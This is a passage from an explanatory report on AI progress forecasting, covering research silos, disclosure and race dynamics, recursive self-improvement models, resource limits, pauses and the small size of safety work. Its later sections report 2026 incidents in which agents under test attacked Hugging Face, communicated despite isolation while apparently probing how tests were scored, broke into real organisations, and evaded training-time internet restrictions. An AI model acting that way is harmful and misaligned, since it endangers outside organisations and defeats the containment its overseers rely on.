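Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Research Evolve?*, studied 32,559 papers on language processing, machine learning and computer vision from 2015 to 2024. Papers in each community drew on their own community 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as chance would predict, and this held in three separate periods. Language processing and vision were furthest apart. Software inferred the links between papers from sentences in them and from how similar their abstracts were, and human checkers agreed with about 80% of a sample. The same pattern appeared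 in actual citations.

These results appear to contradict a common argument that AI has become more unified since 2015. At that time, researchers used one kind of neural network for text and another for images. Now they often use transformers for both, so an improvement in one subfield may work in another with little change.

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) found evidence for both views in 106,622 conference papers published between 2000 and 2024. Transformer papers are among the most cited in four of the five subfields studied. The table gives some of the study's citation ratios, where 1 is the rate expected by chance.

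| Who cites whom | Early ratio | Late ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Vision cites machine learning | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Language processing cites machine learning | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Vision cites itself | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| General AI conferences cite themselves | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Vision researchers now cite both machine learning and one another more. Machine-learning papers cite each of the other subfields at no more than 0.3 times the chance rate, so most citations between machine learning and the other subfields go to machine learning. This fits a field in which everyone takes tools from machine learning and then works on separate problems. A new general method could spread quickly under these conditions, while the obstacles particular to a subfield could remain unknown outside it.

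The two studies' ratios are not comparable, because the highest possible ratio depends on a subfield's size. A subfield that publishes half of all papers can cite itself at most twice as often as chance predicts, while a small one can have a much higher ratio.

Some of the convergence also predates the transformer. *We are Who We Cite* (2023) reports that machine learning's share of the computer-science citations in language-processing papers rose from 3.9% to 10.1% in the 1980s. *Mapping the co-evolution of artificial intelligence, robotics, and the internet of things* (2020) found that the number of citations between AI and robotics papers grew from 1998 to 2017, though part of that growth may only reflect an increase in the number of papers.

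There is little evidence that separation harms forecasts. These studies count citations, and none of them collected forecasts from researchers. A vision researcher might know about the important results in language processing without having a reason to cite them. A proper test would compare the accuracy of forecasts from people who follow several subfields and people who follow only one.

If shared methods have unified AI, forecasting may become harder, because a single discovery or obstacle could speed up or delay every part of AGI at once. In the earlier example with three abilities, independent progress leaves a one-in-eight chance that none of them is ready by 2034. If all three depend on the same method, there is a 50% chance that none is ready by then and a 50% chance that all are.

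### The divide over AI's harms

People who study the dangers of AI have also formed separate groups. AI safety researchers mostly work on keeping very capable systems under control, while AI ethics researchers mostly work on harms from systems already in use, such as biased decisions. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often the two groups work together. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 conference papers published from 2020 to 2025.

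Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same camp, safety or ethics. Only 16.9% of possible safety–ethics pairs could reach each other through a chain of five or fewer co-authorships, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. The divide is therefore real, though moderate by this measure.

Roytburg and Miller also describe the connection between safety and ethics researchers as fragile because it depends on a few people. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two groups. But the figure is 86.4% when the field labels are shuffled, so nearly all of this dependence comes from the general shape of co-authorship networks. Among authors with at least two papers in the study, 51% had used terms from both fields. The study leaves out preprints and company reports, and people can read each other's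 work without writing papers together.

The older labels for this divide, "near-term" and "long-term", add to the confusion about dates. Prunkl and Whittlestone argue in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) that the labels mix up four separate choices. Researchers may study present or much more advanced AI, immediate or distant effects, well-understood or speculative problems, and harms of any size or only extreme ones. These choices often go together, but they don't have to. For example, present-day algorithms could have the long-term effect of entrenching inequality for generations.

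Prunkl and Whittlestone give an example of the resulting misunderstandings. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI being close. The real disagreement was about whether work on the danger was important and feasible yet, which a better forecast would not have settled.

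These labels no longer fit well. Some forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so a "long-term" problem could arrive before a government has finished regulating a "near-term" one. Prunkl and Whittlestone also warned that two opposing camps could neglect issues that belong to neither, such as the effects of existing trends over five to ten years. Many current forecasts for AGI fall within that period.

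### What companies know and others do not

A researcher can read papers from another subfield but has no access to another company's private records. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later without disclosing its size, training data or the computing power used. The 2022 survey of AI researchers closed at about the time the training ended, so nearly all respondents were predicting the future of language models without knowing what the best one could already do.

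A constant delay between finishing AI systems and releasing them does little damage to forecasts, because it shifts the whole trend by the same number of months. Changes in the delay do more damage. If the delay grows from three months to nine over a year, the public sees only six months of progress, so AI seems to be advancing at half its real speed. If the delay instead shrinks from nine months to three, the public sees 18 months of progress in a year and may think that AI has sped up.

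The publication of METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic moved Lifland's median by about three years, which shows how much private measurements can matter. Anthropic's staff could have studied the underlying records earlier, and outsiders still cannot check most of them.

People who expect slower progress also depend on the companies for data. Naam bases his estimates on figures that OpenAI and Google chose to release, and neither he nor the forecasters he criticises can tell how typical those figures are. The companies' methods are just as hard to check. For example, outsiders do not know whether GPT-6 Astra's jump in score on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 came from a new idea.

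Partial disclosure can make AI look better than it is. Google reported that AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. It published a short video of the work, but not the source code or the agents' logs. Without those, nobody outside Google could check whether the agents had copied existing code.

Insiders also have incomplete information. They know their own company's unpublished results but not its rivals', and they may give too much weight to what they see every day. This might help explain why the company leaders in Todd's scoring tended to expect things too soon.

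### When more information raises the danger

More openness would help forecasters, but it would also show companies how close their rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which that knowledge can make a disaster more likely.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 to 1, and the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

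A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters relative to cutting corners, so skill mostly decides the race when μ is large.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth es more to it than a rival's victory, so it gains εes/μ. It also takes an extra risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when:

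s = μ/(en)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2 would do so, and the risk of disaster would be zero.

If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks to make up for their weakness. A team with capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1.

If every team's capability is public, only the leader's margin, Δ, matters. To draw level with a leader whose safety is s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ, and winning would then be worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). These values are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can be that safe without tempting the second team to undercut it. The leader's safety therefore rises with its margin, from almost none when it is barely ahead to complete safety when Δ is at least e.

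The formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0% | 70% | 19% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. It is much less realistic now that companies constantly test their own systems. Their practical choice is between the last two columns, and which is safer depends on how hostile the rivals are. Publishing everyone's capability raises the risk from 33% to 42% in the first row but cuts it from 70% to 19% in the last. With an enmity of 0.1, the leader takes no risks once its known lead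 reaches just 0.1.

The number of teams can matter more than what they know. If the first row had five teams instead of two, the risk would be 60% when no team knows any team's capability and about 67% in the other two cases.

The percentages illustrate incentives and are not estimates of real risk. The model assumes that teams choose their level of safety once, that one winner takes everything and that safety always slows a team down. If better safety methods also made AI more useful to customers, companies would have less reason to cut them. The model also has no regulator and no way for teams to teach one another safety techniques. *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each team takes more risk than it wants because no agreement binds the others. Public information could make a binding agreement possible by letting each team check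 that the others were keeping to it. Armstrong and colleagues recognise this, and note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

The effect of disclosure therefore depends on what companies reveal and to whom. A company can share a way to detect dangerous behaviour without revealing to rivals who is ahead. Publishing a training method might help forecasters, but it could also speed up every competitor, which was Anthropic's stated concern about the evidence it removed from METR's assessment. A company could instead show its records in confidence to a regulator, or to outside evaluators working inside the company, as some proposals suggest. These reviewers could then judge how fast AI was advancing without telling competitors how far ahead or behind they were.

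## What could speed up or slow the trend

Anyone who extends a past trend assumes that the forces behind it will stay about as strong. AI that does AI research could push progress above the trend. Shortages of chips, electricity, money or data could hold it below, and so could a decision by companies or governments to slow down. Any of these could move the date of AGI by years, and nobody has measured them well.

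### A model of the research feedback loop

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mostly about how far progress can accelerate once AI systems do the research that improves AI. Many people call this feedback recursive self-improvement, but METR (2026) noted in July that some use the term for any such feedback, some only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others for AI that improves itself without human help. Two people who agree on every fact can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

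A formula that economists use for technology in general makes the question more precise. Let A be the capability of AI and R the research effort that goes into improving it. Then:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

The growth rate is the percentage by which A rises in a given time, and c is a constant. λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If it is lower, the extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. β measures how fast research gets harder. If β is 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate once A has doubled.

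As long as people do the research, the number of researchers has to keep rising to hold the growth rate steady. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that this has happened in fields from farming to computer hardware. Its co-authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

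Now suppose that AI does all the research. Chips that run a thousand automated researchers can run two thousand once the software is twice as efficient, so R doubles whenever A doubles. The formula then becomes:

growth rate of A = c′ × A^(λ − β)

where c′ is another constant. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if it is smaller. With β at 1, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 15% if λ is 1.2 and lowers it by about 13% if λ is 0.8.

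The automated workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. An AI produces roughly half a million tokens on a task that takes a person a working day, so they estimate that these chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes AI that matches expert researchers and costs no more to run than today's systems.

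Chan and colleagues think software improvements now take 4.5 months to halve the computing power needed for training. The next table shows the model's predictions if the first doubling of A takes that long. Nine doublings multiply A by 512.

| λ − β | Change in growth rate with each doubling | Time for nine doublings | Growth rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | +31% | 17 months | 11 times the original |
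| 0.2 | +15% | 25 months | 3.5 times |
| 0 | None | 41 months | Unchanged |
| −0.2 | −13% | 75 months | 0.3 times |

The first row uses the central figures from Chan and colleagues, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. They got these by averaging estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made for three subfields of AI. At the end of those 17 months, AI would advance as far in about five weeks as it now does in a year.

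These figures are very uncertain. Growth accelerates when λ divided by β is more than 1, and in two of the three subfields the 90% interval for that ratio includes values well below 1. A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It implies that twice as many researchers would make 2.6 times as much progress, although Chan and colleagues expect researchers to duplicate work. Ord (2026) treats 1 as the upper limit for this reason in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The most likely explanation is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers, and that some of the progress attributed to the researchers came from the extra chips.

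If λ is 1 and β is still 1.01, the acceleration disappears. If the estimated ratio of λ to β is correct instead, a λ of 1 implies a β of 0.72, and growth still becomes ten times faster in about two years. Other errors could make the true ratio higher. For example, most estimates leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its initial training.

### What can weaken the loop

In the model, research effort consists only of labour, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If effort is instead the square root of the product of labour and chips, and the number of chips is fixed, doubling the automated workforce raises effort by only 41%, because each researcher can run half as many experiments. This halves the effective value of λ from 1.40 to 0.70, below the β of 1.01. Each doubling of A then lowers the growth rate by about 19%, whereas in the table's first row it raised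 the rate by 31%.

On those figures, the loop accelerates only if labour counts for more than 72% of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites one estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models, and another that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research in 2024 went on experiments. Both suggest that chips matter a great deal. But these shares describe companies where people do most of the research, and a company with millions of automated researchers might learn more from each experiment.

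The limit is tighter still if experiments have to grow with the largest AI systems. Chan and colleagues say that, in that case, the limited data available rule out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. More efficient software would not remove the limit, because it reduces the computing power needed for full-scale training and for experiments by the same proportion. But researchers can already use very small systems to predict some results for large ones. Nobody outside the companies knows how far this works, and possibly nobody inside them does.

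AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power for training, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Total efficiency rises by a factor of only 1.8, and further improvements to that process could never raise it by more than a factor of 2. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls at whatever AI cannot yet improve. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an example from June. As Claude produced more code at Anthropic, human review became the new bottleneck.

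AI may also be using up the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to orchard robots that pick only the low-hanging fruit. Adding such robots would bring a large early gain, but that gain would be weak evidence of how quickly the higher fruit could be picked.

Each round of improvement takes time as well. In the first row of the table, the ninth doubling takes about 16 days, but training a leading AI system can take three months or more. To keep that pace, a company would have to fit several doublings into each new system or improve a system repeatedly without retraining it from the beginning. Ord shows that capability cannot approach infinity by a particular date unless the time for each round shrinks towards zero. With a fixed time per round, growth could still be faster than exponential, because each round could bring a larger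 gain than the last. Ord does not expect anything to become infinite in reality, but a model of this kind can fit a long stretch of rapid progress and fail only near the end.

Researchers cannot tell whether the AI self-improvement loop has become self-sustaining just by checking whether progress has sped up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that the loop can reach that point before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without a self-sustaining loop. If companies learn from one another's advances, the industry as a whole can also reach that point before any single company does, so a measurement taken inside one company could miss it.

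### How strong the loop is now

*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes two views of AI's current role in research. Some observers see the beginning of a loop in which AI helps build better AI, while others compare AI to the spreadsheet, which made people more productive without improving itself.

AI companies' own use of AI has grown. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing all their code themselves, to pasting in short pieces from chatbots, to having agents write entire files. Chan and colleagues report that the AI-written share of Anthropic's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. An OpenAI chart, reproduced on a programmer's blog (Willison, 2026), shows that its researchers' median spending on coding agents rose from close to zero in February 2026 to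 roughly $600 a day by late August. These are all the companies' own figures, and they measure how much staff use AI, not how much faster the research goes.

Anthropic's most ambitious measure is the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", meaning work that Claude completes with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so their mistakes could affect the result.

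If Claude did its 26% share of the research instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the time, which makes research 35% faster, not 26%. The true figure could be higher because AI also helps with the work that people lead, or lower if Claude is leading extra projects that nobody would otherwise have bothered with.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop can already sustain itself by asking how much each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of capability, would have to raise research productivity. They assumed that research effort and the efficiency of AI software had both been tripling every year, so a given percentage increase in effort eventually produces an equal percentage increase in efficiency. They estimated that multiplying training compute by ten adds about 15 points to the index. With those values,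 the loop sustains its own acceleration if each point makes research at least 15% more productive.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI gave programmers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a compounded gain of about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. A gain of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive.

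Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling over 16 points would be only about 4% a point. But the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average over all 16 points would not show. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each of those four points added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect has probably been increasing. Two of them wrote in METR's July note that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

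Measures of Anthropic's progress also leave room for disagreement. The company found no sustained twofold acceleration, while METR's November estimate was about twice the historical rate. Both can be right if the increase was recent or slightly less than twofold. Naam's figures for real work at OpenAI are evidence for a weaker feedback loop. If AI were already speeding up research dramatically, the effect should soon appear in such work, though probably first in tasks that are easy to check.

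AI still has weaknesses as a researcher. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced staff can solve in hours or days. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test of choices that come up during research, in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Company staff see more of the evidence, but they also have more reason to believe in their employer's plans. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI's inputs, computing power and software efficiency combined, would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster gave an 8%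 chance. Both groups answered before most of the growth in AI-led research.

### Chips, electricity, money and data

Progress so far has relied on rapid growth in computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used to train notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that software efficiency has improved about threefold a year. By their conversion, the two trends together would raise the Epoch index by about 17 points a year, close to its recent pace.

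If training compute only doubled each year, the rise would shrink to about 12 points. If compute stopped growing, the rise would be about 7 points, and METR's time horizon would take more than eight months to double, compared with three or four at the full rate. To make up the difference, software would have to improve about 2.4 times as fast as it has. The feedback loop could therefore offset a severe chip shortage only if it became considerably stronger than it is in the latest estimates.

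The slowdown could also be worse than this, because some software improvements, including the transformer, bring large gains only in very large AI systems. If companies could no longer build larger systems, they would also gain less from new software. But researchers may have found so many improvements of this kind because they expected ever more chips, in which case a shortage would lead them to look for improvements that don't depend on very large systems.

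Limits on training time and data could start to slow progress around 2027 and 2028. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the leading training runs will stop getting longer by around 2027. A company that trains a system for six months instead of three doubles the computing power it uses without buying more chips, but it cannot keep extending the run forever. They also cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress.

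The forecast of a data shortage is less convincing than it was a few years ago, because training on problems whose answers can be checked automatically needs fewer human examples. AI research suits this method too, because an agent can change a program and quickly see whether it runs better. Biology is harder, since an experiment may take weeks and give an ambiguous result. A data shortage after 2028 might therefore barely affect an automated AI researcher but still delay AI that can do most knowledge-work jobs.

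Money is harder to replace. According to Chan and colleagues, AI companies already spend a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. An industry that spent 1% of GDP and tripled its spending every year would be spending 27% of it three years later. Cheaper chips would delay the problem, but growth that fast cannot last unless AI makes the whole economy much larger.

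*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* describes how AI development could speed up. AI raises economic output, part of the extra income pays for more research, and the research improves AI further. A single company can benefit in the same way long before GDP changes. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue is growing about threefold a year. But they note that investors provide most of the money, so spending on chips could fall if investors lost confidence, even while the technology was still improving.

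Securing power and land causes delays that money cannot always solve. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and over three years it led them to cancel projects worth $85 billion, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Chip factories and data centres take years to build, so companies could not fix a serious shortage in 2028 by ordering more chips that year.

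The Decoder reports that in June Anthropic described a future in which limits on chips or energy flatten the trend, but considered it unlikely because no flattening was visible. This shows that supply has kept up so far, but it is weak evidence about 2028, because spending can triple every year without any sign of trouble until it becomes unaffordable.

### The choice to slow down

Companies can also slow AI development on purpose, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its report *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training exercises for several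 weeks.

According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI said in September that it would pause all other training of its most capable models after an agent got round restrictions on internet access during training. The pause would also cover testing and any operation that let the models use tools. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

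Pauses of a few weeks barely change a forecast measured in years. A longer pause by only one company would delay progress by less than the length of the pause. Suppose the leader stops for six months and its closest rival is two months behind. The rival catches up after two months and then moves ahead, so the best AI in the world arrives only two months later than it would have. The leader can also buy chips during the pause and make up some of the lost time afterwards.

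The Next Web reports that Anthropic made a similar argument in June, saying that a pause by one company would only change who was in front. Anthropic called for a system that would let companies in several countries slow down or stop together and check that the others had done so.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a first step towards pacing AI development: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate how fast they advance, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators whatever its rivals did, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that, according to the news agency ANI. Neither company has promised to stay below any particular speed. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had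 delayed a model over safety concerns.

To enforce a limit on AI development, outsiders would need the information that embedded evaluators collect, but the evaluators do not slow development by themselves. Chan and colleagues compare them to the inspectors that America's nuclear regulator stations at power plants. An evaluator who can only write reports has much less influence than one whose objection stops a training run.

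GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues, lists a speed limit on AI capabilities among the options for governments. In the first row of the feedback model's table, nine doublings take 17 months. If a rule required each doubling to take at least 4.5 months, the nine would take 41 months, giving society two more years to adapt to the same AI. If the feedback loop were weak, the rule would cause almost no delay, because progress would already be slower than the limit. Regulators would first need a measure of capability that companies could not easily manipulate, and the problems with METR's and Epoch's measures show that this is hard to design.

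Limits also have drawbacks. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to hold back every company except one it favours. A delay would postpone medical treatments and other benefits.

The United States government has so far refused to slow AI. CBS News quoted Donald Trump in late September as saying that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". In the same week, he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. A few days earlier, the US government had announced a dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The dialogue and channel could help if the two governments wanted to negotiate a limit, though neither has agreed to one.

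Policy can change quickly. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the Trump administration had favoured leaving AI companies alone, yet reacted when Anthropic developed Mythos. They take this as a reason to give political barriers more weight in forecasts. A serious accident might lead to strict limits within weeks, while fear of a Chinese lead could bring more public funding for chips and fewer planning restrictions.

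### Forecasts that change what happens

Forecasts about AI can affect how it develops. Investors who expect AGI in a few years pay for data centres, which may make it arrive sooner. A company that expects a rival to reach AGI first may cut its safety testing. A government that expects an enemy to gain a decisive advantage may speed up its own programme or, as Chan and colleagues warn, threaten to attack first.

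Publishing a forecast can also make what it predicts less likely. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher has a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 if nobody slows down, and a 10% chance if governments impose limits. If the chance of limits is one in ten, the right forecast is 46%. If publishing that figure alarms enough people to raise the chance of limits to four in ten, the right forecast drops to 34%, although the technology hasn't changed.

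If the forecaster then published 34%, people might relax and make limits less likely again. A stable forecast has to allow for its own effect. In the simplest case, where the chance of limits equals whatever figure the forecaster publishes, the stable forecast is about 36%. Real forecasters have no formula for the public's reaction, and they cannot know which of many competing forecasts a government will believe.

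Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by giving a separate figure for each policy. Lifland and colleagues do this in part by making their dates conditional on no substantial slowdown. If a slowdown happened, an uneventful 2027 would not show whether those dates had been right. A successful pause therefore makes it harder to find out whether its supporters were right about the danger.

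## How little work on safety and control adds to the uncertainty

How dangerous AGI will be depends partly on whether adequate safeguards are ready when it arrives. Most published forecasts estimate when AGI will arrive but not when the safeguards will be ready. Safety researchers develop these safeguards by working on ways to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect and limit harm when they do not. So few people do this work that there is little evidence about how long it will take.

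### The size of the field

The most quoted measure of safety research is its share of AI publications, about 2%. The figure comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks scientific papers. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, and an update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, counted about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. Annual safety output roughly quadrupled over each period, but its share was about 2% both times because other AI research grew too. By comparison, medical uses of AI account for about 10% of AI publications, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

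The share may have changed even though it is 2% in both periods. A rounded 2% can mean anything from 1.5% to 2.5%, and the two periods overlap in five of their six years. The share also varies by country. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* puts it at 5% for American papers from 2017 to 2021.

ETO's *How we define AI safety* counts research on unwanted bias, on explaining an AI's decisions and on coping with noisy data as safety research, along with work on making AI follow human intentions. A paper on removing bias from credit scores therefore counts, although it may not help control a superhuman AI researcher. The definition mostly excludes public policy and research agendas. ETO's count of papers also omits unpublished company research and articles that appeared only in Chinese, and ETO warns that the software it uses to sort papers makes mistakes.

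Safety research has grown much faster at the three leading machine-learning conferences, where its share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. These figures use a narrower definition of safety and rely on a language model to classify papers by their titles and abstracts. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 were on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. Only 55 were on testing for dangerous capabilities, and nine were on control, which aims to limit the harm an AI can do even if it is working against its users. The count of nine understates the amount of work on control, because much of it appears in blog posts and company reports.

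Headcounts are even less certain. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column from March, looked at how AI companies divide their staff. The companies would not give Olson figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a business-intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles and other public sources. According to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, which reprinted the column, Glass.ai found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3%. The count included temporary fellows and people who report bugs for a reward. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimate too low but still gave no figures of their own, and xAI did not reply.

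About 1,100 people at companies, charities, universities and governments worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 of them did technical research, twice as many as three years earlier. This estimate includes only 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, whereas Glass.ai found 119 safety staff there. It also misses academics who do relevant work without calling it AI safety. Even so, the technical workforce is growing far more slowly than the computing power used to train leading models.

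Grants for AI safety have barely grown in recent years. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field based on 323 recorded events, lists about $242 million for 2022 and 2023 and $335 million from 2024 to mid-2026. That is a rise from $121 million a year to $134 million. The later figure is about 0.1% of the annual revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July 2026. The totals leave out what the companies themselves spend on safety, which is probably the largest omission, and about $268 million that investors put into safety start-ups.

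A grant recorded as safety spending does not always pay for safety research. In 2017, most of the technical safety funding from Open Philanthropy, then the field's main donor, was a single $30 million grant for OpenAI's general support. Companies can also drop their commitments to safety work. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that in July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling superintelligence and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later. Anyone who had relied on that promise to estimate when safeguards would be ready would have had to redo the estimate.

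### Dangers found late

When few people test AI systems, a dangerous ability can exist for months before anyone looks for it. Suppose there are 24 such abilities to check and each check takes a team one month. A single team would check each ability once every two years, so a new one would go unnoticed for a year on average. Four teams would cut that to three months. If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold during the one-year delay but less than twofold during the three-month delay. Testers check the most worrying abilities first, but this helps only with dangers they have already thought of.

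Late discovery also misleads forecasters, because they learn when somebody noticed an ability, not when it first appeared. The same shortage of people and money makes the trends they use less reliable. METR, for example, lacks measured human times for most of its longest tasks.

The incidents of summer 2026 show how far safeguards had fallen behind. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

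On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests the company had set up incorrectly. The news agency Anadolu reported that the tests dated back to April. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

At both companies, AI systems could attack real targets before their developers could reliably contain them. More safety researchers might not have prevented this, because a badly configured test is an ordinary engineering mistake that more careful security staff might have caught. The public knows only about incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, so nobody can calculate how often containment fails.

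OpenAI's later experience is better evidence about timing. The company strengthened its controls before restarting its delayed training run, but an agent got round its restrictions only about three weeks later, in September. OpenAI therefore seems to have misjudged how long it would take to make safeguards adequate for systems it already had. It is much harder to estimate this for AGI, which nobody can test yet.

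### Two unknown dates

Suppose safeguards will be ready at the end of 2034, however fast AI develops. On the example timeline, there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives first. If more staff could finish the safeguards by the end of 2030, that chance would fall to about 36%. If AGI did arrive first, people would have to live with it for a time without adequate protection, though disaster would not be certain.

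A year gained before 2034 reduces the risk more than a year gained later, because the example timeline puts more probability on each of the earlier years. Each year of delay between 2027 and 2034 adds about 3.6 percentage points to the risk, and each year of delay between 2034 and 2045 adds about 2.3 points.

When safeguards will be ready may be as uncertain as when AGI will arrive. Someone who accepted the example timeline, but knew only that safeguards would be ready between the end of 2028 and the end of 2045, could put the chance of AGI arriving first anywhere from 29% to 75%. Removing that uncertainty would take evidence about the safeguards, such as how many problems remain and how quickly researchers have solved similar ones, rather than a better AGI forecast.

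Hiring more people helps only if they can work in parallel. Suppose the safeguards need eight more years of work from the end of 2026 at current staffing. Twice as many people would finish in four years if they could divide the work perfectly. If half the work has to be done in sequence, they would need six years, four for that half and two for the rest. The table gives the chance that AGI arrives before the safeguards are ready.

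| Share of the work that must be done in sequence | Staff doubled | Staff quadrupled |
|---|---|---|
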